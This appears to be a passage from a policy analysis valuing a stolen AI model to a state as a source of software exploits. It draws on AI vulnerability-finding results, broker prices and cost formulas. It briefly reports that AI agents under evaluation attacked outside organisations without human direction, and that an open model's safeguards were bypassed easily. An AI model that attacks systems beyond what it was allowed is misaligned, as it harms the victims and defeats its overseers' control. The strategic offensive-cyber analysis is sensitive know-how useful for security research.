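A state that uses a model to replace exploits that no longer work needs to know how many new ones the model will produce and at what cost. Developers usually publish the number of flaws their models have found, which is much larger than the number of exploits an intelligence agency could use.

### The stages and the cost formula

A model first produces a candidate report, which describes a possible flaw. Somebody then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the model or a person tries to write an exploit for it. Against a well-defended target, that exploit must be combined with others in a full chain. The last stage is a usable exploit, one good enough for a real operation. Some candidates fail at every stage.

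Pesoli and colleagues give a formula for the cost of a flaw that an attacker could exploit:

cost per exploitable flaw = (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N × π_s × π_e)

The numerator is the total spent on generating candidate reports (C_G), checking them (C_V) and finding out whether the real flaws are exploitable (C_I). In the denominator, N is the number of candidates, π_s is the share that are real security flaws, and π_e is the share of those flaws that are exploitable. If $50,000 of spending produces 100 candidates, half of them real and a tenth of those exploitable, each of the five exploitable flaws costs $10,000, compared with $500 per candidate.

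Pesoli and colleagues wrote mainly for defenders, who can stop once they know a flaw is dangerous. A state would have to add the cost of building full exploit chains and making them reliable, and allow for the exploits that fail at either stage.

### What Mythos Preview did in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's best-known result is from a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Carlini and colleagues gave the model flaws that its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. Opus 4.6 had turned them into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

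Many of the 181 successes must have used the same flaws, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had accepted only 22 of Opus 4.6's reports as vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed those flaws by the time of the test. The test used a stand-in for the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's sandbox or its other defences. Anthropic had said that these defences would have stopped Opus 4.6's exploits, although a full attack does need an exploit of this kind. The test therefore shows a very large improvement at one stage of an attack.

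In another test, the model had to find flaws itself. Carlini and colleagues ran it once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused about 600 crashes, and in ten cases it took complete control of what the program did next. Opus 4.6 never gained complete control in the same test.

The most quoted costs come from a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had been in the code for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but a valuation has to use the $20,000 total because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts the cost at $417 to $833 per unchecked finding.

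The most serious flaw the $20,000 search found in OpenBSD was an old one that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. It might help with sabotage, but an agency could not use it to break into a machine and read files.

Results on other software varied widely:

| Target | What the model achieved |
|---|---|
| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found a 17-year-old flaw and, without human help, wrote an exploit that takes over certain servers from the internet |
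| Linux, from outside the machine | Found many flaws, but could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans |
| Linux, from an ordinary user's account | Wrote nearly a dozen exploits that combine two to four flaws to take full control |
| Software that separates customers on a shared cloud computer | Found a serious flaw, but could not produce a working exploit |
| FFmpeg, a video program | Found several flaws for about $10,000, including a 16-year-old one that would be hard to exploit |

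The model also wrote browser exploits, and Anthropic's researchers worked with it on one chain from a web page to the core of the operating system. For phones, Carlini and colleagues mention a lock screen bypass and flaws that gave them full control of a device, but they don't mention a remote iPhone chain of the kind brokers pay most for. They were still withholding most of their exploits, so the list is incomplete.

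### How many of the reports are real

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay by security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, compares Anthropic's announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic said that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but it did not say how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Checking the output of a model that raises thousands of false alarms still takes many skilled people.

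Schneier and Lie also expected the model to do worse on software unlike its training data, such as industrial control systems and medical devices. If they are right, the model is weakest on the obscure products where exploits should last longest, unless its owner has specialists who can guide it.

The following month, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated.

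Software maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than the model did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of findings about five months after the project began. Among the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, who works for the security data firm VulnCheck, also counted 202 fixed findings and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Five reports about the widely used program curl yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

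The withdrawals do not show that most of the reports were wrong. Fixed findings, including two duplicates, made up 45% of those with a final outcome, but more than 2,000 others were still waiting for one. Maintainers can reject a false report faster than they can fix a real one, so rejections are probably overrepresented in the early outcomes. Anthropic's dashboard also gave a higher figure of 421 fixes, which would raise the share to 63%. Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

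Some of the disagreement is over what counts as real. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and Carlini and colleagues say that every one was a true bug. Mozilla accepted 22 (19.6%) as vulnerabilities. Both can be right, because a bug can be real without being useful to an attacker. The 22 accepted vulnerabilities are therefore a better starting point for estimating the supply of exploits.

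Mozilla's later results with Mythos Preview are better evidence that the model finds real flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Pesoli and colleagues report that 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had to fix each flaw itself, so it had little reason to spend time on false reports.

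In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), Schneier objected that Anthropic still would not release details, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The first objection is fair, but the second is harder to reconcile with the Firefox results. Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many vulnerabilities there as Opus 4.6, although Mozilla's search methods had also improved. Schneier and Lie had pointed out that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models. But Aisle showed its models the relevant code, which removed most of the search, and did not ask them to build working exploits.

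By the autumn, low false-alarm rates were no longer unusual. Lbath and colleagues report that 94.5% of the findings from one system using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly released model, proved true in October 2026. With good tools, false alarms may remove only about a tenth of the candidates, and far more drop out at later stages.

### From a real flaw to a full chain

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) followed a set of flaws through the middle stages. They gave Anthropic's models recent security fixes and asked them to work backwards to produce first a crash that proved they had found the flaw, and then an exploit. The models had three attempts at each step.

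| Mythos Preview's results | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Core of Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed flaws | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Flaws it could exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Share exploited | 44% | 38% |

Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that Xiao and colleagues tested with its safeguards off, could trigger nearly as many flaws, 11 in Firefox and 15 in Windows. But it exploited only two of the Firefox flaws and none of the Windows ones. Counting only the flaws they triggered would make the two models look similar, even though their value to an attacker was very different.

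The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 including failed attempts, or about $2,000 each. This is a better figure than the $50 for the OpenBSD run, but it leaves out the cost of finding a flaw, because the fixes showed the model where to look. The Windows exploits also need an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself, without the browser's sandbox.

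Some of Mozilla's 271 vulnerabilities let an attacker escape that sandbox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) explains that these escapes assume the attacker has already taken over the part of Firefox inside the sandbox. To test an escape, the model may rewrite that part as if an earlier exploit had succeeded. A real attacker would also need that earlier exploit.

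The scarcer type of exploit limits the number of separate chains. Suppose a state has 30 exploits for the JavaScript engine and five sandbox escapes. It could pair them in 150 ways, but if Mozilla fixed the five escapes, all 150 chains would stop working. For a valuation, the state has about five chains and 25 spare engine exploits.

Nobody has published the share of AI-written exploit chains that are good enough for a real operation. The nearest evidence is from July 2026, when, according to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked other organisations' systems without human direction. The agents found and exploited unknown flaws over days to weeks, and one victim, the AI company Hugging Face, confirmed the attack. AI-written exploits can therefore work against live targets. An intelligence agency would also need its exploits to go unnoticed, but this incident doesn't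 show how often they would.

### Exploits made from unreleased fixes

The research organisation Epoch AI tested a more complete attack on Firefox with GLM 5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026 for anyone to download. Mozilla's source code is public, so a fix often appears there before users receive it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model used such fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

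Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including earlier trials and building a realistic test environment. That averages about $17,000 for each of the six exploits. The team spent a similar amount on Chrome without success, and including it would raise the average to more than $33,000.

Which figure to use depends on how many exploits the attacker makes. If set-up accounts for about $94,000 of the Firefox spending, an attacker who made a new exploit every week for a year would pay roughly $2,800 for each, compared with about $95,000 for an attacker who needed only one.

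These exploits would also work against most users for only a few days, because Firefox now updates every week. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. For a state using the same method, the fix would have disabled that part of several exploits at once.

The failure on Chrome is weak evidence that AI models can't exploit it. XBOW's team built its Chrome exploit chain with an OpenAI model that same month. Ament and colleagues also expected a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to do this kind of work better than GLM 5.3.

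GLM 5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits within about four months. In a comparison by Anthropic, cited by Lbath and colleagues, GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the open model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM 5.3, but Epoch AI's team also met no refusals from the model. A state could therefore have had much of this ability by August 2026 without stealing anything, which shortens the lead it would have gained from a model stolen in April.

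### Putting numbers into the formula

No single study measured every term in the cost formula, so this rough estimate combines figures from different sources. Suppose a search costs $20,000 and yields 40 candidates, as on OpenBSD, and 90% of them are real. Checking each candidate takes an hour at $175, which is within the range that Pesoli and colleagues use, so checking all 40 adds $7,000. Trying to exploit the 36 real flaws at $750 each, the average for the Windows flaws, adds $27,000, for a total of $54,000.

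| Share of real flaws exploited | Basis | Exploits | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Windows fixes | 13.7 | $3,900 |
| 10% | Assumed middle value | 3.6 | $15,000 |
| 1.6% | Crashes in open-source projects | 0.6 | $94,000 |

The top row is probably too optimistic, because Microsoft had already judged the Windows flaws worth fixing as security problems. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because the model had only one run at each entry point and many of the crashes were minor. If one exploit in five were good enough for a real operation, a usable exploit would cost five times as much, or about $20,000 to $470,000. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and the range excludes the work of chaining exploits together.

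The estimate suggests that AI does not necessarily make exploits much cheaper to produce. BUSBY's figure of $30,000 per exploit, which excludes failed searches, is in the same range. The gain in speed is clearer. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, while Mythos Preview wrote its eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours, though these were much less complete. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. A state short of experts might value being able to produce exploits without them more than a lower cost.

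Most of these costs are what a customer would pay to use the model through its developer's service. A state with stolen weights would pay for chips, electricity and staff instead. Its cost per run could be lower if it kept the chips busy, or much higher if it had to buy them for a few searches.

### Why cost does not set the price

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study that valued exploits by how much money a thief could steal with them. It tested smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation, AI agents searched 2,849 recently launched contracts and found two new flaws, whose exploits could have taken $3,694 in total. Running OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the models tested, on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the average profit would have been $109 per exploit. If a contract with one of these flaws had held $10 million, the same exploit could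 have been worth millions and cost no more to write.

This method suits thieves because the exploit's value is the money in the contract. An agency that wants someone's messages has no such figure, and an expensive exploit may be worth nothing to it. Thousands of scans failed to produce a remote Linux exploit and were worthless to an attacker. The FreeBSD exploit took only hours, but it could be very valuable to an agency whose target runs a vulnerable server.

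A low production cost can eventually bring prices down, but only if many sellers can produce the same thing. Until then, a state that makes a $5 million iPhone chain itself saves more than $4.5 million, whether the chain costs $20,000 or $470,000 to make. For a Cisco exploit that a broker values at $100,000, the state would save $80,000 at the lower production cost, but at the higher one, buying the exploit would be cheaper.

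## How many exploits a state can use before their value falls

Broker prices come from a market where a buyer gets a few good exploits a year, but a stolen model might write hundreds. Valuing each one at a broker's price would overstate their total worth, because a state has a limited number of targets and limited staff to run operations against them.

### The first chain and the tenth

An exploit's marginal value is what it adds to the exploits a state already has. Suppose a state wants to read the messages on one model of phone. Its first full chain gives it access, and a second is a spare in case the first stops working. A tenth adds almost nothing, because the state very likely has a working chain already.

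The value of a spare depends on how quickly chains fail. Suppose the access is worth $10 million, the state needs it six months from now, and chains fail independently. If each chain has a chance p of surviving that long, the nth chain adds:

$10 million × p × (1 − p)^(n−1)

The table applies this to two kinds of chain. One needs three flaws, each of which dies at RAND's old rate of 0.145 a year. The other lasts six months on average, within the three-to-eight-month range estimated above for a phone chain in 2026.

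| | Old death rate | Six-month average life |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving six months | 80% | 37% |
| Value of the first chain | $8.0 million | $3.7 million |
| Value added by the second | $1.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Value added by the third | $310,000 | $1.5 million |
| Value added by the tenth | $3 | $59,000 |
| All ten together | $10.0 million | $9.9 million |
| Ten times the first | $80 million | $37 million |

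Valuing ten exploit chains at ten times the value of the first overstates their total value by a factor of eight at the old failure rate and almost four at the faster one. Spares are worth more when chains stop working sooner, so a state has reason to want more of them now than it did ten years ago. But chains that share a flaw can fail together, so ten of those might be worth little more than one.

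An exploit chain for a different phone opens devices that the first chain cannot, so it is not a spare. The number of exploits a state can use therefore depends a good deal on how many different products its targets use.

The number of exploits a state buys also indicates how many it can use before their value falls. If a state would have bought 20 exploits this year, a model that writes them saves it the price of 20. A 21st is probably worth less to the state than the asking price, because otherwise the state would have bought that one too. This reasoning fails if the state wanted more exploits but could not find a seller, as may happen to a country under sanctions.

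### What governments and brokers spend

The best public figure for a government's purchases comes from the secret US intelligence budget for 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked. It includes $25.1 million for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities" under GENIE, the NSA's programme for breaking into foreign computers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that this would have bought 100 to 600 exploits a year, which cost $40,000 to $250,000 each at the time.

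In that estimate, the $25.1 million is everything the NSA spent on flaws. But the sum appears in a list of increases over 2012, so the agency was probably already buying some. It may also have written its own exploits, which would not show up as purchases. The NSA could therefore have used more exploits than estimated. Even so, the increase was less than 4% of GENIE's $651.7 million budget, and at Crowdfense's 2024 prices it would buy only three to five iPhone chains.

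Crowdfense's $30 million is the total for all the rewards in its programme, SC Magazine reports. It would cover four to six iPhone chains, with little or nothing left for other products. If a model wrote 50 iPhone chains, pricing each at $5 million would value them at $250 million, more than eight times Crowdfense's budget. Other brokers have budgets too, and Crowdfense could ask its customers for more money, but no public evidence suggests that buyers would take 50 chains at that price.

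Known use of zero-days is also small. Pesoli and colleagues cite Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers exploited worldwide in 2025. A model that produced 100 usable exploits a year would exceed that total. The true total must be higher, since Google can count only the attacks that somebody noticed.

Spyware costs less per target when a customer buys more. On a leaked 2016 price list in Ellis's compilation, NSO Group charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones or Android phones, or $65,000 each, on top of a $500,000 installation fee. Ten more targets cost $15,000 each, and a further hundred cost $8,000 each. Part of the discount is possible because NSO spends little to infect another phone with the same exploit chain. Total spending can still be large. The Mexican government disclosed 31 contracts for NSO's Pegasus spyware between 2011 and 2018, worth $61 million.

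### Zerodium's surplus in 2020

A broker has refused to buy exploits at least once. In May 2020 Zerodium announced it had received too many iPhone exploits and would stop buying several types, including those that run code through the Safari browser and those that escape an app's sandbox. CyberScoop's *Zero-day broker* reports that Zerodium had recently cut its top offer for a Safari exploit with a sandbox escape from $500,000 to $200,000. Zerodium's chief executive, Chaouki Bekrar, said it was now paying "$0 for such exploits as we don't want them anymore".

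The exploits worked as well as they had a few months earlier, but Zerodium already had enough. Only Zerodium knew how many it had received, and a broker benefits when sellers believe prices are falling. Still, refusing to buy is more credible than advertising a high price, because a broker that turns good exploits away may lose them to a rival.

Bekrar would not speculate about the cause. Other researchers suggested that more people had started looking for flaws in Apple's products because the company had opened its bounty programme to the public, and that some of them then found Apple too difficult to deal with.

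Zerodium expected the surplus to be temporary. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Expects iOS Exploit Prices to Drop as It Announces Surplus* reports that its pause in buying was to last two to three months. By 2024 Crowdfense was offering up to $3.5 million for a Safari exploit, though its requirements may have been stricter than Zerodium's. A surplus from a model could last longer because the model can keep searching after each batch of fixes.

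### Prices since April 2026

No broker appears to have published a new price list since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and no sale from that period has become public. Any claim about how AI has affected exploit prices therefore rests on indirect evidence.

Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that prices have kept rising despite AI and that the best exploit chains now sell for $7 million to $9 million. Those figures match Crowdfense's 2024 offers, so they cannot show what happened in 2026. Vlcek was also writing for Aisle, which sells AI tools for finding flaws. His more useful point is that the best exploits might keep their value because, as public models make ordinary flaws easy to find, buyers will pay more for the few that the models miss.

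The evidence that supply is growing is better. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which public AI models searched for one serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best model available eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another run in September cost about $4. Xint sells security testing and chose a single flaw, so the result may not be typical. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) also suggests that supply is growing, since the model behind XBOW's six-day Chrome chain was publicly available. But these are production costs and times, and neither case shows a buyer paying less.

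d'Antoine wrote in August that some customers may believe they can now make all the exploits they need, which would reduce demand and push prices down. With no recorded sales to check, the 2024 offers are still the best available prices for a handful of exploits. Nobody can say how far prices would fall if a state or broker had hundreds to sell.

### Staff, infrastructure and secrecy

Breaking into a machine is an early step in an intelligence operation. Before that, people must choose the target and find out what devices and software it uses. Afterwards, they must maintain the access, collect the data and work out what it means. According to the Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, GENIE had implants (hidden software that keeps access open after a break-in) on 68,975 machines in 2011. Its staff of 1,870 made full use of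 only 8,448 of them, or 12%.

The NSA set these targets for 2013:

| Stage | Target for 2013 |
|---|---|
| Implants in place worldwide | 85,000–96,000 |
| Accesses in active use | 9,000–10,000 |
| Accesses cited in intelligence reports | 750–800 |

On these targets, fewer than 1% of the implants would lead to a citation in a report. More exploits would have increased the first number in the table, but not necessarily the last. But an unused implant still has some value. One official told the Post that spies may leave a way in and return when they need it, and Ellis cites a US advisory reporting that Chinese hackers had been inside American infrastructure for at least five years.

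The rest of GENIE's budget shows some of what else an operation needs. The NSA was paying for covert listening posts, networks to carry stolen data and training for analysts and operators. It also asked for $5.5 million to test implants against security software before using them. A state that stole a model would still need most of this.

A state may also leave working exploits unused to stay hidden. If each operation has a 2% chance of discovery, the chance that a target discovers at least one of 50 operations is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Ellis argues that a discovered exploit can be worse than worthless to its owner, because it may reveal the attacker and help defenders recognise similar tools.

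A larger stock of exploits can reduce that damage. An agency that uses a different exploit for each important target loses only one when a target finds it, as long as the operations do not share other tools or servers. The NSA said the $25.1 million was partly for diversifying its tools, so it evidently saw value in having more than one way to break in.

### Why few AI-found flaws appear in attacks

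In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared VulnCheck's records of attacks with 1,061 disclosed flaws that researchers had found with help from AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws in the first half of 2026 was about the same.

Garrity also found that software makers and others disclosed 45% more flaws than in the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, a number similar to those in 2024 and 2025. Attackers as a group do not seem to have been short of flaws, although many of the extra ones may have been too minor to interest them.

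These figures are a poor guide to secret use by states, because the 1,061 flaws in Garrity's sample had all been disclosed, usually so that the software's maker could fix them. A flaw that a state's model finds and the state keeps secret cannot enter the sample until someone else discloses it or catches the state using it.

How attacks are discovered creates another gap. Three organisations, Patchstack, CrowdSec and ShadowServer, were the first to report 191 of the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list. They mainly watch for attacks on websites and internet servers, where an attacker may try the same exploit thousands of times. They would probably miss an exploit chain that an intelligence agency used once against a diplomat's phone.

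The period was also short. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing began in April and that Microsoft and OpenAI announced similar programmes in May. Evidence of exploitation typically appeared 80 days after a flaw was published, so attacks using many of the flaws these programmes found would not have shown up by the end of June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published three months later, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

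### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Stolen passwords are the most obvious substitute for exploits, and substitutes limit what a buyer will pay. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in with stolen credentials in 22% of breaches and by exploiting flaws in 20%. Mandiant, a firm that investigates breaches, put exploits at 33% and stolen credentials at 16% in the same year. In Verizon's 2026 report, exploits became the most common way in, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Both firms count criminal attacks as well as spying, so the shares for intelligence agencies may be quite different.

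Much of this exploitation relies on N-days. Only 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list showed signs of attack on or before the day they were published. An agency whose target is slow to update can often use an N-day for almost nothing and save its zero-days for better-defended targets.

A state can also use insiders instead of exploits. An employee of a ministry or a telephone company may be able to copy the information it wants. Operation Zero got eight exploit components from one employee of a defence contractor. A state can also break into communications networks. Ellis cites the Chinese campaign known as Salt Typhoon, which broke into nine US telecommunications companies and reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. A state with that access can listen to some calls without hacking anyone's phone.

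i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, charged about $55,000 for access to Vietnam's economy ministry and sold email accounts for $10,000 to $75,000 each, according to its leaked files. Its customers were paying for information and had little reason to care whether i-Soon used a zero-day, an old flaw or a stolen password.

These prices limit what an exploit is worth for ordinary targets. If a state used a $5 million phone chain only to read email, it would have to open 67 accounts to bring the cost per account down to i-Soon's highest price, and 500 to reach its lowest. The chain would make more sense if i-Soon could not open the target's account, or if the state also wanted the phone's location and private messages. Ellis accepts that Crowdfense's offers of up to $9 million are evidence that some buyers still pay for the ability itself.

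### How a model could increase demand

The NSA's figures date from a time when people did most of the work, though the agency was already trying to automate it. The Post reported that the NSA had introduced an automated system, TURBINE, which could manage "potentially millions of implants". GENIE had 21,252 implants in 2008 and was expected to have four times as many by the end of 2013.

AI can now take over more of the labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes freely available software that uses AI agents to automate each step of an intrusion, with users ranging from state services to lone individuals. If a model did half the work of GENIE's 1,870 staff, at $150,000 a person, it would save $140 million a year. That is more than five times the $25.1 million for buying flaws, and exploit prices don't include it. The model's value to a thief includes only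 the labour that a public model could not have supplied, which may be a small part of the total.

A model could also reach targets that never justified the cost of a custom exploit. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a 2026 essay, points out that an AI agent does not get bored and will search for as long as its owner wants. Suppose access to each of 1,000 specialised products is worth $50,000 to a state. If a usable exploit costs $100,000, none of the products is worth targeting. If it costs $20,000, the low end of the production costs estimated in the previous section, the state gains $30,000 from each product, or $30 million in total. At the high end, $470,000, none is worth targeting.

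Brokers rarely list such products, so their prices don't include this gain. Exploits for them are traded to some extent on criminal forums. In the BI.ZONE study that Antipov describes, 37% of the zero-day listings fell outside the main product groups, including exploits for payment terminals, office telephone systems and network storage. The sellers evidently expected to find buyers, though their claims are unconfirmed.

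Some states are better placed than others to use a large supply of exploits. i-Soon worked for 43 provincial and municipal security bureaus in China, each with its own targets. Ellis describes Chinese buyers as willing to accept cheap, unreliable exploits and to move on to other unpatched targets when one stops working. Chinese groups can also start using an exploit quickly. In 2021, one was attacking Microsoft's Exchange mail server two days before Microsoft learned of the flaw, and several others joined within a day of the fix.

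If each of those 43 bureaus could use five exploits a year, together they could use 215, more than twice the number of zero-days Google saw in use worldwide in 2025. Most would probably be for ordinary business software and network devices. At Crowdfense's price of $100,000 for a Cisco exploit, all 215 would be worth $21.5 million, about the same as four iPhone chains.

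## A worked estimate of what the model is worth

The best exploit prices available date from before AI models were finding flaws in large numbers. To value a stolen model with these prices, a state must first adjust them for the shorter lives exploits now have, then subtract the value of what it could have achieved without the theft. Every input in the calculations below is illustrative, so the results show how the estimate changes with the inputs and are not a forecast for any particular model.

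### Updating an old price

Suppose a working exploit gives its owner a benefit worth f dollars a year. At a death rate of h, the chance that it still works after t years is e^(−ht). The owner also values future benefits less than present ones, at a yearly discount rate of r, so a benefit t years away counts for only e^(−rt) of its full amount. Adding up the benefit over all future years gives:

value = ∫₀^∞ f × e^(−ht) × e^(−rt) dt = f / (r + h)

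If a buyer expected a death rate of h₀ and paid a price P that matched the exploit's value, then f must have been P × (r + h₀). When the death rate changes to h₁ and the yearly benefit stays the same, the exploit is worth:

new value = P × (r + h₀) / (r + h₁)

Peter Williams's largest known contract promised $2 million for one tool. At that price, with a discount rate of 5% and RAND's death rate of 0.145, the implied benefit is $390,000 a year. If exploits now last six months on average, h₁ is 2, and the same exploit is worth $390,000 / 2.05, or about $190,000, a loss of more than 90%.

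The loss is much smaller if buyers never expected exploits to last as long as RAND's did.

| Life the buyer expected | h₀ | Implied yearly benefit, f | Value if it now lasts six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years, RAND's average for one exploit | 0.145 | $390,000 | $190,000 |
| 2.3 years, for a chain of three such exploits | 0.435 | $970,000 | $470,000 |
| 1 year, the estimate of one exploit seller | 1 | $2.1 million | $1.02 million |

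A buyer who pays $2 million for one year of access must value each year more than one who pays the same for seven. The middle row is probably the best guide to full chains, but nobody has published how long buyers expected their access to last.

In the formula, the benefit also continues for as long as the exploit works. A buyer who needed access for only six months would lose less from a shorter life. At RAND's old rate, cutting off the benefit after six months reduces the fall from $2 million to about $1.3 million. f could also rise, because access to a well-defended phone may be worth more per year if chains fail so often that few agencies can keep one working.

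### Ten chains in six months

Claude Mythos Preview's best-known test produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine. These were repeated attacks on the same few flaws, in an engine running without the browser's sandbox. Pricing each one as a separate full chain at $2 million, for a total of $362 million, would overstate their value.

Suppose instead that the model gives a state ten usable chains during a six-month lead, each for a different product. At the values in the table, the ten together are worth $1.9 million, $4.7 million or $10.2 million before costs. Correcting the count divides the $362 million by 18, and allowing for shorter lifespans divides the result by a further 2 to 10.

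Crowdfense's 2024 list implies an average price of roughly $2 million across ten products. The midpoints of its price ranges for the iPhone, Android, Safari, Chrome, Windows, Microsoft Office, web servers, Exchange, Cisco and Fortinet add up to about $19.5 million. But the two phones account for 57% of that total, and the phones and browsers together account for 87%. A model that could exploit only the other six products would save the state less than $2.5 million at the old prices, even before any adjustment for shorter zero-day lifespans.

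The state should not credit the theft with the whole life of each chain. Some of that life falls after openly released models have caught up, when the state could have made a similar chain anyway. If it makes the chains at an even pace over a lead of T years, and k stands for r + h₁, the share of their value that falls within the lead is:

1 − (1 − e^(−kT)) / (kT)

With k at 2.05 and T at half a year, the share is 37%. The three totals fall to about $0.7 million, $1.8 million and $3.8 million. This may subtract too much, because an open model would also need time to produce its first chains.

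### Continuous access

Counting chains misses part of what makes a model different from a purchase. A buyer whose exploit stops working must go back to the market, whereas a state with a capable model can try to make another. What the state gains is then continuous access to certain platforms, such as a type of phone or a browser. If it keeps n platforms open for the whole lead time, the benefit is:

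value = n × f × T

The estimate no longer depends on the death rate h₁, but it still depends on h₀, which sets f. Ten platforms for half a year are worth $1.95 million if f is $390,000, and $10.5 million if f is $2.1 million. These totals are close to those from the earlier method only because the assumed life of a chain and the lead time are both six months.

| Average life of a chain | Ten chains, each valued over its whole life | Ten platforms open for six months | Chains needed to keep them open |
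|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $3.7–20 million | $1.95–10.5 million | 15 |
| 6 months | $1.9–10.2 million | $1.95–10.5 million | 20 |
| 3 months | $1.0–5.2 million | $1.95–10.5 million | 30 |

Shorter lives therefore raise the work but not the benefit, as long as the model can keep up. In practice there will be gaps between chains. If each replacement takes d years to build, the platform is open for a share 1/(1 + h₁d) of the time. With a month to build each replacement, the share is 86% for chains that last six months and 50% for chains that last one month. A state may be able to fill some gaps with N-days, at least against people who are slow to update.

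Ongoing access may also be worth more than purchase prices imply, because buyers often pay for upkeep separately. In Ellis's example, a $7 million chain needed $2.4 million of maintenance a year. At the same ratio, a $2 million chain would cost $690,000 a year to maintain. A buyer who thought that chain worth buying and maintaining must have expected a benefit of at least $1.08 million a year, even at RAND's death rate. Access to ten platforms for half a year would then be worth $5.4 million. The state would save the upkeep only to the extent that the model could do the repairs.

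### What exploit suppliers sold for

Companies that make exploits also offer continuous access, and investors have valued several of these companies. In 2018, the US defence contractor L3 Technologies agreed to buy Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. The two firms became Trenchant, which Williams later stole from. CyberScoop's *L3 Technologies acquires two hacking companies* reports that the two firms sold zero-day exploits to the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

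L3 Technologies' *L3 Strengthens Intelligence Collection and Surveillance Capabilities With Cyber Acquisitions* gives the price as about $200 million, plus up to $32 million in shares if sales grew. L3 expected the business to add $65 million to sales in 2019. The price was about seven times the business's estimated operating profit before items such as tax and depreciation, which implies a profit of about $29 million and running costs of about $36 million a year.

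Doing similar work would not make a stolen model worth $200 million. If f in the valuation formula is the company's profit, a price of seven times profit implies that r + h is 1/7, or about 0.14. With a 5% discount rate, h is about 9%, so the buyer was allowing for the business to decline by about 9% a year. The company could outlast its exploits because it had staff to replace them. A stolen model can also replace exploits, but other people will soon have models that do the same.

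Half a year of Trenchant's sales, about $32 million, is a fairer comparison. Those sales were to several governments, which could all use copies of the same exploit, and they included other software and services. If the five allied countries had each paid an equal share, one country would have paid about $6.5 million for half a year. The equal split is made up, but the result falls within the $2 million to $10 million range for ten platforms.

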